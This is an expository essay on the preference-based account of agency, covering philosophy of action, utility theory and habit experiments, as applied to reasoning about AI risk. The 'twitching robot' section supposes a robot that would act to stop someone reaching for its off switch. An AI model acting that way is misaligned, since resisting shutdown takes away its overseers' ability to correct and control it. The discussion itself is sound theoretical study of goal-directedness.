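# Humans as goal-pursuing agents: the preference-based account of agency and its use in reasoning about AI risk

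## What the preference-based account of agency says

An agent, in the most general sense, is something that can act. On the preference-based account, an agent is a system that prefers some states of the world to others and acts to bring about the ones it prefers. Human beings are the model case. Economists describe buyers and sellers this way, many philosophers explain ordinary human action in closely related terms, and computer scientists have adopted the account to describe the machines they want to build. It also underlies much of the debate about AI risk, because people who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous usually picture it as having preferences and the ability to act on them.

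David Poole and Alan Mackworth give a short version of the preference-based account in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023). They write that purposive agents prefer some states of the world to others and try to reach the ones they prefer most. A state of the world, or world-state, is a way the world could be, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. A preference ranks one state above another. Poole and Mackworth also use "agent" more broadly. In the first edition they counted the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents alongside people and dogs, because all of them act in an environment, and they called whatever lacks preferences "nature". Only purposive agents are agents in the preference-based sense. Poole and Mackworth point out that a system without preferences does not care where it ends up, so its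 actions make no difference to it.

The account has two qualifications. First, treating something as purposive is a modelling assumption, which may suit one task and not another. Someone who trains dogs to find drugs does well to treat a dog as wanting things, while someone designing a robot to cross a park may only need to treat a dog as a moving obstacle. Second, an agent need not know its preferences. A thermostat senses the temperature and turns a heater on or off. Its designer built in a preference for a pleasant room, although the thermostat arguably does not know about it.

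The two qualifications are slightly at odds. If purposiveness is a modelling assumption, the thermostat's preference is part of someone's description of the thermostat, but if the designer put the preference there, it is a fact about the device that a complete description would include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the same division among philosophers. Some hold that attributing beliefs and desires is appropriate wherever it predicts behaviour well, but most defenders of the belief-desire theory also require the right internal states.

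### The parts of the account

The preference-based account of agency involves five things: the possible states of the world, the agent's beliefs about them, its preferences among them, the actions open to it, and the choice it makes based on these.

A woman about to walk to work sees dark clouds. She cares about four possible world-states, which she ranks from best to worst: arriving dry and empty-handed, dry with an unopened umbrella, slightly damp under an open umbrella, and soaked. She believes that rain is likely, that an umbrella would keep most of it off, and that hers is in the hall cupboard. She can take the umbrella or leave without it, but she cannot stop the rain. Taking it rules out both the best outcome and the worst. Her ranking alone does not determine whether she should take it, because that also depends on how likely rain is and how much worse getting soaked is than carrying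 an umbrella. The formal theory therefore replaces the ranking with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. The woman decides to take the umbrella and goes to the cupboard, and if it is not there, she looks by the door.

A change in her beliefs, preferences or options can change what she does. If she leaves without an umbrella, she may believe the clouds will pass, she may like rain, or she may have lent the umbrella to a neighbour. An observer who sees only her behaviour cannot tell which, and has to assume something about her beliefs and options to infer her preferences.

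The thermostat has the same parts in a very simple form. A sensor reading stands in for belief, and a set temperature stands in for preference. The available actions are "on" and "off", and a fixed rule chooses between them.

### Where the account came from

People explained actions by desires and beliefs long before computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, early modern philosophers, including Hume, commonly held that an event is an action because a desire or an act of will causes it. Donald Davidson gave the idea its modern form in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella wants to do what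 will keep her dry and believes that taking the umbrella will. Davidson called this pair the primary reason for the action and held that it also causes the action.

Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions was controversial. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, and that causation plays no part in the explanation. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet not perform it for that reason. Suppose that Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut, and that he also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Both desires make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, something must distinguish the desire that explains the trip from the one that merely fits it, and Davidson held that only causation can. Some opponents answer that counterfactuals are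 enough to distinguish them, because Larry would have gone even if there had been no soda but would have stayed at home if there had been no haircut.

A preference can cause the movement that would satisfy it without the agent having acted. Davidson gave the best-known example. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand slips open. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not act. So "acts to bring about what it prefers" has to mean more than that a preference causes movement that satisfies it. One popular fix requires the behaviour to be sensitive to circumstances. The woman who finds the cupboard empty keeps looking, so her behaviour meets this requirement. The climber's does not, because his hand would not have worked any harder if the rope had been sticky.

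Davidson's pair shows that the agent saw something to be said for an action, but it also leaves unexplained why the agent chose that action over others that had something to be said for them. In one of Davidson's examples, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it worth doing, even when he gives in. The preference-based account needs a comparison between options, which came from economics and decision theory, where the focus is on an agent who ranks alternatives. Much of Davidson's early work was in decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*.

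AI researchers took the idea of an agent as a chooser from economics. On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, a reference entry that Alex_Altair created describes a rational agent as an entity with a utility function that forms beliefs, works out what its possible actions would lead to, and takes the one that gives it the most utility. An earlier version of the entry traced the concept of an agent to economists' models of human beings. Philosophers trace agency in general back to Aristotle, but the economic history fits the way AI researchers use the word. The entry also quotes a looser definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. That definition doesn't mention preferences, and switching between the two definitions causes a good deal of confusion.

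### Describing people, judging them, and predicting machines

People use the account in three ways, and evidence that matters for one may be irrelevant to another. One use is to describe what people do. If experimenters find that people choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A, that counts against the description. Another use is as a standard of rationality, which specifies what it would be reasonable for someone with given beliefs and preferences to do. The same experiment shows only that people fall short of this standard, not that the standard is wrong. Altair's entry takes this view of human biases.

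Predicting what machines will do is different again, because some of them do not exist yet. An analyst supposes that a capable AI system has preferences and works out what it would do to satisfy them. Human lapses are weak evidence for or against this assumption, because engineers might train a system that is more consistent than any person, or one that has nothing worth calling a preference. On this use of the account, a machine is aligned if its preferences fit those of the people concerned, so that pursuing them brings about what those people want. It is a threat if its preferences conflict with theirs and it is capable enough to act on them.

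### What the rival accounts add

Several philosophers accept that beliefs and desires cause much of what people do, but think this picture misses what is distinctive of human agents. Harry Frankfurt thought it left out people's attitudes to their own desires. The central example in his 1971 article, as set out in lecture notes from Pomona College, involves two addicts who want a drug and take it. One wishes he did not want it, and the other has never considered the matter. Frankfurt called the second addict a "wanton" because he lacks a second-order volition, a desire that some particular desire be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt thought such volitions essential to being a person, and he classed all non-human animals and young children as wantons, however rational they might be.

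An observer who infers preferences from behaviour alone will attribute the same ones to both addicts. A defender of the account can try to accommodate the difference by letting preferences range over world-states that include the addict's own desires. The unwilling addict then prefers a world without the craving to the one he lives in. This records his wish, but it does not explain why the wish, rather than the craving he acts on, should count as his preference. Anyone trying to give him what he prefers will have to choose between them. Frankfurt's answer is that the higher-order attitude represents the person's own view. A well-known weakness of this answer is that it needs a reason to stop at the second order, a problem the Pomona notes raise as a question for students.

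David Velleman drew a more radical conclusion from the possibility of disowning one's desires. In what he named the "standard story" of action, a desire for an end and a belief about the means jointly cause an intention, and the intention causes the body to move. Velleman objected that all of this can happen in someone without that person taking any real part in it. Notes on his paper from the University of Notre Dame list addiction and compulsion as one group of cases and unconscious motives as another. He looked for something in the mind that could play the agent's role and that nobody could disown, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Jennifer Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, rejects both the standard story and Velleman's search. She thinks philosophers should look at the agent's place in the world she inhabits instead of trying to find her among the workings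 of her mind.

Michael Bratman objects that this account neglects how agency extends over time. I may want clean teeth and believe that this requires a trip to the dentist, but still not go until I form an intention to. Intentions settle questions that desires leave open, and they continue to control conduct afterwards. Bratman later added self-governing policies, which are standing commitments about which of one's desires to treat as reasons, and which help give a person continuity over the years. The role of intentions and policies is hard to see in the umbrella case because wanting, deciding and fetching take less than a minute. It is clearer when someone keeps to a training plan on a morning when she would much rather stay in bed. Davidson came to accept that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, though Neil Sinhababu was still defending the view that they do in 2017.

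The biological accounts start instead with the simplest things that act. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions: an agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be the source of its own activity, and it must regulate that activity by some norm. The paper defines an agent as a self-maintaining organisation that helps to sustain itself by adjusting its exchanges with the environment. A bacterium qualifies, even without an inner representation of a goal, because its activity helps to keep it alive. The thermostat does not qualify, because holding the room at twenty degrees does nothing to maintain the thermostat itself. The definition does not exclude non-living things in principle, but Barandiaran et al. thought in 2009 that artificial systems had a long way to go, and *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that language models are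 still not autonomous agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes part of the difficulty to philosophers' habit of starting from human intentional action, which makes it hard to say what simpler kinds of agency are.

Alfred Mele has given the standard reply on behalf of the belief-desire theory. The theory explains what it is to act intentionally and does not claim to explain self-controlled, autonomous or wholehearted action, so Frankfurt, Velleman and Bratman are describing richer kinds of agent. An addict who does not identify with his craving still takes part in what he does, though defectively. Mele adds that a desire could not be the agent, because it cannot deliberate or decide as agents do.

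This reply seems right as a defence of the definition, and a defender of the preference-based account can use it too. But if reflection and planning belong to a richer kind of agency, machines can share the thin core of human agency without having those capacities, so an argument about machines cannot assume them just because humans have them. The reply also does not answer the biological objection that a thermostat is not an agent at all. Someone who wants to count the thermostat as an agent has to say that self-maintenance marks one kind of agent among others.

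Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, make room for all of these. They doubt that anyone can rank agents by level on a single scale once one gets past the bare disposition to give fixed responses to stimuli, which a motion-sensitive light switch has. Instead they give each agent a profile across seven capacities, each a matter of degree:

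- representing the environment, oneself and the behaviours available;
- having goals or values and directing resources towards them;
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
- selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis;
- planning over time and monitoring one's own progress;
- learning from the gap between what one expected and what happened;
- doing all of this without outside control.

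A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a low agency profile, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Both differ in kind from a grain of sand carried by a current, even when the grain's path looks the same as the larva's.

The first four capacities are roughly the preference-based account. Bratman's concern falls under planning, and Frankfurt's under self-reflection, which Chai and Railton place among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. They write that current AI agents stand well above the larva on several dimensions, but that people still specify most of these agents' goals, as when a passenger names the destination and a self-driving car works out the route. Humans form and revise their final goals as well as their plans. The preference-based account does not explain how, because it starts from a ranking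 the agent already has.

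## How preferences over world-states become a utility function

A ranking of outcomes was not enough to settle whether the woman who saw dark clouds should take her umbrella. A utility function can represent more than a ranking can, because the sizes of the gaps between its numbers can matter as well as their order. Preferences must meet certain conditions to have a utility function, and those conditions are stricter when the gaps matter.

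### From a ranking to numbers

A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. If B ≽ A also holds, the agent is indifferent between them (A ~ B). If not, the agent prefers A (A ≻ B). When there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences among them are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent those preferences. One such function gives each outcome the number of outcomes that the agent likes no more than that one, counting the outcome itself. If someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, coffee gets 3, tea gets 2 and water gets 1. Tied outcomes get the same number.

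The recipe fails if either condition is missing. If someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to water and water to coffee, the number for coffee would have to be higher than itself. If someone cannot compare tea with water at all, any two numbers will misdescribe her, because they imply that she either prefers one or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that preferences over a finite set of options have an ordinal utility function if and only if they are complete and transitive. The function is also compact, since ten numbers cover all forty-five pairwise comparisons among ten outcomes.

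"Ordinal" means that only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 2 and −5 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1. The *Preference* section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook contrasts this with cardinal preference, where magnitudes also matter. For example, Sam's preference for cappuccino over black coffee is ordinal information, while how much mess he would tolerate in the kitchen for an exceptionally good cup is cardinal.

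Decisions under uncertainty need cardinal utilities, as a version of the umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Suppose the chance of rain is 60%, and a walker assigns utility 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one, and 0 to being wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has 5, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 8, 4 and 2, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it would have 4, so the walker should leave it. If only the order mattered, the advice would depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

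### Adding lotteries

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure the gaps by looking at which gambles an agent would accept. Their method extends the agent's preferences from outcomes to lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its prizes may themselves be lotteries. Write pA + (1 − p)B for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs four axioms, which have to hold for all lotteries A, B and C:

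- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then for some probability p, B ~ pA + (1 − p)C. Some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing the same third thing into both sides does not change which side the agent prefers.

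Continuity rules out anything so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of being run over. Independence seems just as plausible, though people violate it in some well-known experiments. Whether a rational agent must satisfy the axioms is a separate question. Much of the case that it must rests on money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with.

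Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery that yields outcomes O₁, O₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, … has expected utility p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … . *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the function's existence and uniqueness, written in the proof language Lean 4.

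An example with three drinks illustrates most of the reasoning. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. We can set the utility of coffee at 1 and that of water at 0. These values are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. By continuity, there is some gamble between coffee and water that she likes exactly as much as tea. If that gamble gives her a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, the utility of tea is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

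Now she has a choice between tea for certain and a 60% chance of coffee, with water otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.6, less than tea's 0.7, so she should take the tea. The axioms lead to the same answer without calculating expected utility. A 70% and a 60% chance of coffee can be set up to differ in only one case out of ten, in which the first yields coffee and the second water. She prefers coffee to water, so by independence she prefers the 70% gamble. She likes tea exactly as much as that gamble, so by transitivity she prefers tea to the 60% gamble.

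The same substitution works for any lottery over the three drinks. If a lottery gives a 50% chance of tea, a 20% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, then by independence she can swap the tea for the gamble she likes equally well. This leaves a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 55% chance of coffee and a 45% chance of water. (This assumes that she treats a gamble whose prizes are gambles as a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out.) Every lottery reduces to some chance of coffee, which is its expected utility, and she prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance. The proof is the same with more outcomes, except that the best outcome replaces coffee and the worst replaces water.

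Setting coffee at 5 and water at 1 would put tea at 3.8 and change none of her choices, because tea would still lie seven-tenths of the way from water to coffee. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant never changes her choices, but any other change of scale could. The numbers therefore have no absolute meaning and cannot be compared between people. Two people may both put tea at 0.7 even if one loves coffee and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

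The theorem also does not show that anyone calculates utilities. Rational agents only have to choose as if they did, according to *Decision Theory*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, and they need not even have the concept of expected utility. In the example, an observer assigned tea a utility of 0.7 based on what the woman would choose, so that number is not her reason for choosing tea. A creature of habit, a careful deliberator and a machine that looks up its answers in a table could all have her utility function, so the function is not evidence of how they make their choices.

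### What the preferences are about

The axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. It could be the final state of the world, the whole history that led there, or a history that includes the agent's own actions. Poole and Mackworth distinguish two kinds of goal along these lines. An achievement goal, such as Sam having his coffee, concerns a final state, while a maintenance goal, such as not making a mess or hurting anyone, has to hold in every state along the way.

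Suppose a man promised his aunt before she died that he would look after her garden himself, and nobody else knows about the promise. A gardener offers to do the work for free, and the garden would look the same either way. The man declines because he wants to keep his promise, though we would expect him to accept if we described outcomes only by the garden's condition and his free time. A world-state that includes everything he cares about must therefore include the history that led to it, because the garden's present condition doesn't show whether he kept his promise.

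The observer can repair the model by describing the outcomes more fully, as "garden tended, promise kept" and "garden tended, promise broken". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same method for lying, where the description of each possible outcome of a lie can include the lie itself. But the man's attitude to promises could take more than one form. Suppose he could keep two other promises by breaking this one. If he ranks histories by how few promises he breaks, he will break this one. If he still refuses, he is concerned with the act he is now choosing, and the utility function has to penalize that act specifically. If nothing could outweigh a broken promise, his preferences violate the continuity axiom. He would also find it hard to do anything, because almost any plan carries some small chance of making him break his word.

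Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, which suits a raffle with known odds better than a bet on the weather. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that preferences among acts can determine an agent's probabilities and utilities together, provided that the agent can rank every way of pairing states of the world with outcomes. When outcomes are described in detail, some of these pairings make no sense. If lemonade is better on a hot day, the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather", and Savage's agent must then rank an act that yields lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. Richard Jeffrey avoided this by letting agents rank propositions of any kind, including propositions about what they themselves do. In his version, however, the same preferences can fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities.

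### The twitching robot

A more serious difficulty is that describing outcomes in more detail lets a utility function fit more behaviour, and there is no obvious limit on how much detail to include. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) shows that any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does after each possible history. For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and any system that acts differently scores less.

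Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximise expected utility in the sense just given, and nobody can exploit either, yet neither seems to be trying to achieve anything. Shah finds it hard even to say that the twitching robot has preferences. He adds that such a robot could in principle be intelligent, with an accurate model of the world that never affects its movements.

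The construction needs one change if the robot can be switched off. With a running total of points, a robot that briefly stopped twitching to block the switch could earn more points afterwards than it lost. The actual robot, which just twitches, would then no longer be maximising its utility function. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this. A robot that wants to twitch as much as possible has a reason to protect itself that a merely twitching robot lacks, though the two may look identical for long stretches.

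This does not contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern. Most of their axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who watches one history unfold in a predictable world sees no choices between lotteries. The observer only needs a consistent ordering of histories, and ranking the actual history first is enough to provide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness also holds automatically if preferences are just dispositions to choose, because an agent always ends up doing something.

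Shah responds to the argument that a very capable system would look to us like a maximiser of expected utility, and that such maximisers pursue their goals in dangerous ways. He accepts the first claim but denies that the second follows from the theorem. He also agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot. But that is a fact about the people who build machines, so an argument that relies on it does not rest on the mathematics alone.

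Decision theorists face the same problem when they try to defend the axioms against counterexamples. In an example of John Broome's, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, so his preferences run in a circle. But he may think it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have visited Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, the circle disappears. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines this strategy and discusses Broome's warning that it can leave the axioms with nothing to forbid. Some theorists accept that result and use expected utility to organise a description of a person's beliefs and desires, which the person cannot fail to fit. This is a respectable use of the theory, but it no longer predicts what the person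 will do.

### Getting predictions out of the model

The most direct fix is to let utility depend only on outcomes that the observer lists beforehand. If a delivery robot is modelled as caring only about where the coffee is at noon and having more charge left in its battery, then carrying the cup round the building and back to where it started is evidence against the model, because the trip uses charge without changing where the coffee ends up. The list has to be fairly coarse. If the final state includes a record of every movement, ranking final states rules out no more behaviour than ranking histories does. The observer must also exclude an agent that is indifferent to everything, as one of Savage's axioms does, because any behaviour would fit such an agent.

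Restricting preferences to final states also excludes sensible people. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends where she began with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Shah similarly argues that utility functions over snapshots leave out things that matter, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have one.

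Another repair keeps utility functions over histories but penalises complicated ones. A function that needs a separate entry for every history is only a record of the behaviour. Shah expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple. But penalising complexity does not rule out the twitching robot. "One point per twitch" is a very simple utility function, and it fits the robot's behaviour as long as nothing threatens the robot. It fails only when someone reaches for the off switch, because a robot that maximised twitches would try to stop them and this one does nothing.

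Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) deals with this better by comparing the utility model with other ways of predicting the system. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to an observer if the observer's best way of predicting it is to treat it as maximising some utility function. One version of the test compares the effort each method takes. For example, it is easier to predict a chess program by asking what one would do to win than by working through its code by hand. Another version compares the lengths of programs that make the predictions. A program that predicts the robot by repeatedly printing "twitch" is much shorter than one that models the world, works out what each possible movement would lead to, and then selects twitching. The robot therefore fails the test, even though a utility function fits its behaviour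 perfectly.

In the discussion below the post, Shah objected that some of his relatives have no better way to model a laptop than as something pursuing a goal, but they should not conclude that it might take over the world. This seems decisive against the version based on effort if the aim is to learn about the machine, since the verdict changes with what the observer knows. The version based on length does not depend on the observer, but it does depend on the programming language. Fernandez notes that the choice of language can shift the comparison only by a fixed amount. For a simple system, though, that may be enough to reverse the verdict. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that predicts a system's behaviour.

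Grace rejects the assumption, which underlies the whole exchange, that an agent's coherence can be judged only from its behaviour. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. An observer can always suppose that the program wanted this exact sequence. But if the program's internal workings in fact favour better memberships and lower costs, and weigh them differently from one comparison to the next, the program is incoherent even if an observer can find preferences that fit its behaviour. This makes the theory falsifiable, but it requires a claim about internal structure. Grace acknowledges that it is not obvious what inside a creature would count as a preference.

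An observer can use the preference-based account to predict an agent's choice if the agent cares about features of the world that the observer can specify before seeing that choice, and keeps weighing them in much the same way when its options change. The tea example relied on this premise. The observer measured tea against one gamble and predicted a choice against another, which works only if tea is the same outcome both times. If tea offered beside a 70% gamble and tea offered beside a 60% gamble are different outcomes, the first choice has no bearing on the second, and the woman can take the second gamble without breaking an axiom. The premise is safe for tea and coffee because we know roughly what people want from a drink. For an unfamiliar machine, someone has to establish it from the machine's design and training or from what it does when circumstances change.

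## How to tell whether a person or a program is pursuing a goal

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may be doing it in order to eat, or only because the lever is there and pressing it has produced food before. An action is goal-directed if it depends on the outcome the agent expects, so that the agent stops once it no longer wants the outcome or the action no longer produces it. A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers whether or not the agent still wants the result. The two look the same as long as circumstances stay the same, so psychologists change the circumstances and watch what the animal does.

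### Making the reward worthless

The standard method is the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed for rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. When they return the rat to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat cannot learn during the test that pressing earns food it no longer wants. If it presses less than it would for food it still wants, it must know that pressing produces pellets, and how much it currently wants them must affect what it does. The preference-based account requires both this belief and this preference.

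After moderate training to press a lever for food, rats press less once they no longer want the food. After very long training, they keep pressing, so an observer who inferred their preferences from their lever-pressing would get them wrong.

For years only one experiment had shown the same shift in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for M&Ms and corn chips over either one day or three. They then let each person eat one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. Afterwards, the people with one day's practice pressed less for that snack, but those with three days' practice kept pressing for it.

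De Wit and her colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to create habits in healthy people by giving them more practice. In the shock experiment, a signal on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the participant could cancel by pressing a left pedal in time. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participant, and kept showing the signals for both wrists.

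| Task | People | Training compared | What happened after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Responses fell by 74 percentage points on the disconnected side and 2 on the other |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Responses fell by 79 points on the disconnected side and rose by 1 on the other |
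| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | People pressed mainly for the coins that were still worth points |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Presses per second for the devalued snack fell by 0.24 after short training and 0.40 after long |
| Pressing keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Presses per second for the devalued snack fell by 1.1 after short training and 1.65 after long |

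None of the five experiments showed that longer training made people less sensitive to the loss of value. The noise experiment came closest (p = 0.062), but even there the people with the most practice were, if anything, more flexible than those with an intermediate amount. In the other three experiments that used rewards, Bayesian analysis gave moderate evidence that the amount of training made no difference. The two snack experiments were close copies of Tricomi's, and her team's effect was large enough that 16 people should have been enough to detect it.

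People still pressed to some extent for snacks they no longer wanted, but they did so after one day of training as well as after three. In the popcorn experiment, the researchers then told people to press only for the snack they preferred and showed each picture for less than a second. On average, people pressed about 22 times out of 27 for the preferred snack and fewer than 3 out of 27 for the other.

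One possible explanation is that healthy people form habits in such tasks but easily override them. Another is that three days is too short. De Wit and her colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit.

Pool and colleagues, who tested people at several sites, and Gera and colleagues, who scanned people's brains as Tricomi had, also found no effect of training. But most of their participants hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, and both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, since they didn't have to eat it immediately and might have been saving it for later.

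Vázquez-Millán and his colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Of 107 students, 71 clearly cut back their pressing for it and 36 adjusted much less. Clearly cutting back was more common after three days of training (40 of 52 students) than after one (31 of 55). The students who adjusted less rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant than the others did, so some of them may not have taken in the instructions. Someone who keeps pressing, like the woman who leaves home without an umbrella, may therefore have a mistaken belief or a goal the observer overlooked.

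Experimenters can also keep the reward the same and break its link with the action. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of extra training reduced their key presses just as much as people with less training.

In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a phone game in their daily lives, and those who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation, as expected. Surprisingly, the most engaged players, who got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a one-hour session, but the researchers had to exclude about 30% to 50% of participants and had not yet compared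 the results with people's everyday habits.

Time pressure brings out habits more reliably, but only habits of a certain kind. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained 57 people for six days, over 1,440 trials, to contact four organisations on behalf of a character called Sam. Some organisations wanted a phone call and others a visit by bicycle, and the rewards were meeting people or seeing nature. Then 29 of the participants learned that Sam was bored with one of the rewards, so they should no longer respond to the organisations that led to it. The other 28 learned that two organisations had switched between phone and bicycle. Everyone had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

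Even with less than half a second to respond, people in the devaluation experiment held back on about 83% of the trials where they should have. They also failed to respond on about a fifth of the trials where the reward still had value, so part of this is slowness. Extra time did not significantly change the 83% figure. In the switching experiment, people with less than half a second were right on 64% of the trials for organisations that had switched, compared with 89% for the others. With more time, this 25-point gap shrank to about 8 points.

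*The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) reports a related effect. More practice made people slower to replace an old response with a new one under time pressure. On this evidence, a few days' practice has more effect on which response people have ready than on whether they act to get things they no longer want.

### Planning ahead in the two-step task

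Another way to look for goals is to check whether people use what they know about where their actions lead. Researchers call a choice model-based if it relies on an internal model of the situation, and model-free if it repeats whatever was rewarded before. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task designed so that the two strategies lead to different choices.

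Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On every trial they first chose between two Tibetan characters. One character led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen the other 30%, and the other character had the opposite odds. They then chose between two more options on the screen they reached, each with a slowly changing chance of a money prize.

Suppose a woman picks the character that usually leads to the pink screen, but reaches the blue screen instead and wins. If she repeats what has paid off, she will pick the same character next time, whereas if she plans, she will be more inclined to switch, because the other character is more likely to lead to blue. If the win makes reaching the blue screen worth 10 pence more to her, the other character becomes worth 7 pence more and the one she chose becomes worth only 3 pence more.

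Daw and colleagues found both tendencies. Fourteen of the 17 people were more likely to repeat their first choice after winning, however they had reached the prize. For 10, the effect of winning depended on whether they had reached the prize by the usual route, which is the sign of planning. Seven people showed both effects. When the researchers fitted a formula that mixes the two strategies, the median weights were 39% model-based and 61% model-free. These weights describe how much each strategy contributed to the value people placed on the first choice, not the share of trials on which they planned.

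The proportions also depend on the set-up. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that the original task gives people little incentive to plan. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* (2023) cites earlier work in which people relied mostly on planning after a story about magic carpets explained every part of the task. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), 21 people did a similar task without knowing which feature of their first choice determined what came next. Only 9 leaned towards planning, and the group as a whole showed no sign of planning.

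The 61% also doesn't measure the share of habit in human choice. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation, while model-free learning was unrelated to that sensitivity. The phone-game researchers instead found that model-free learners were more likely to be goal-directed and that model-based learning made no difference.

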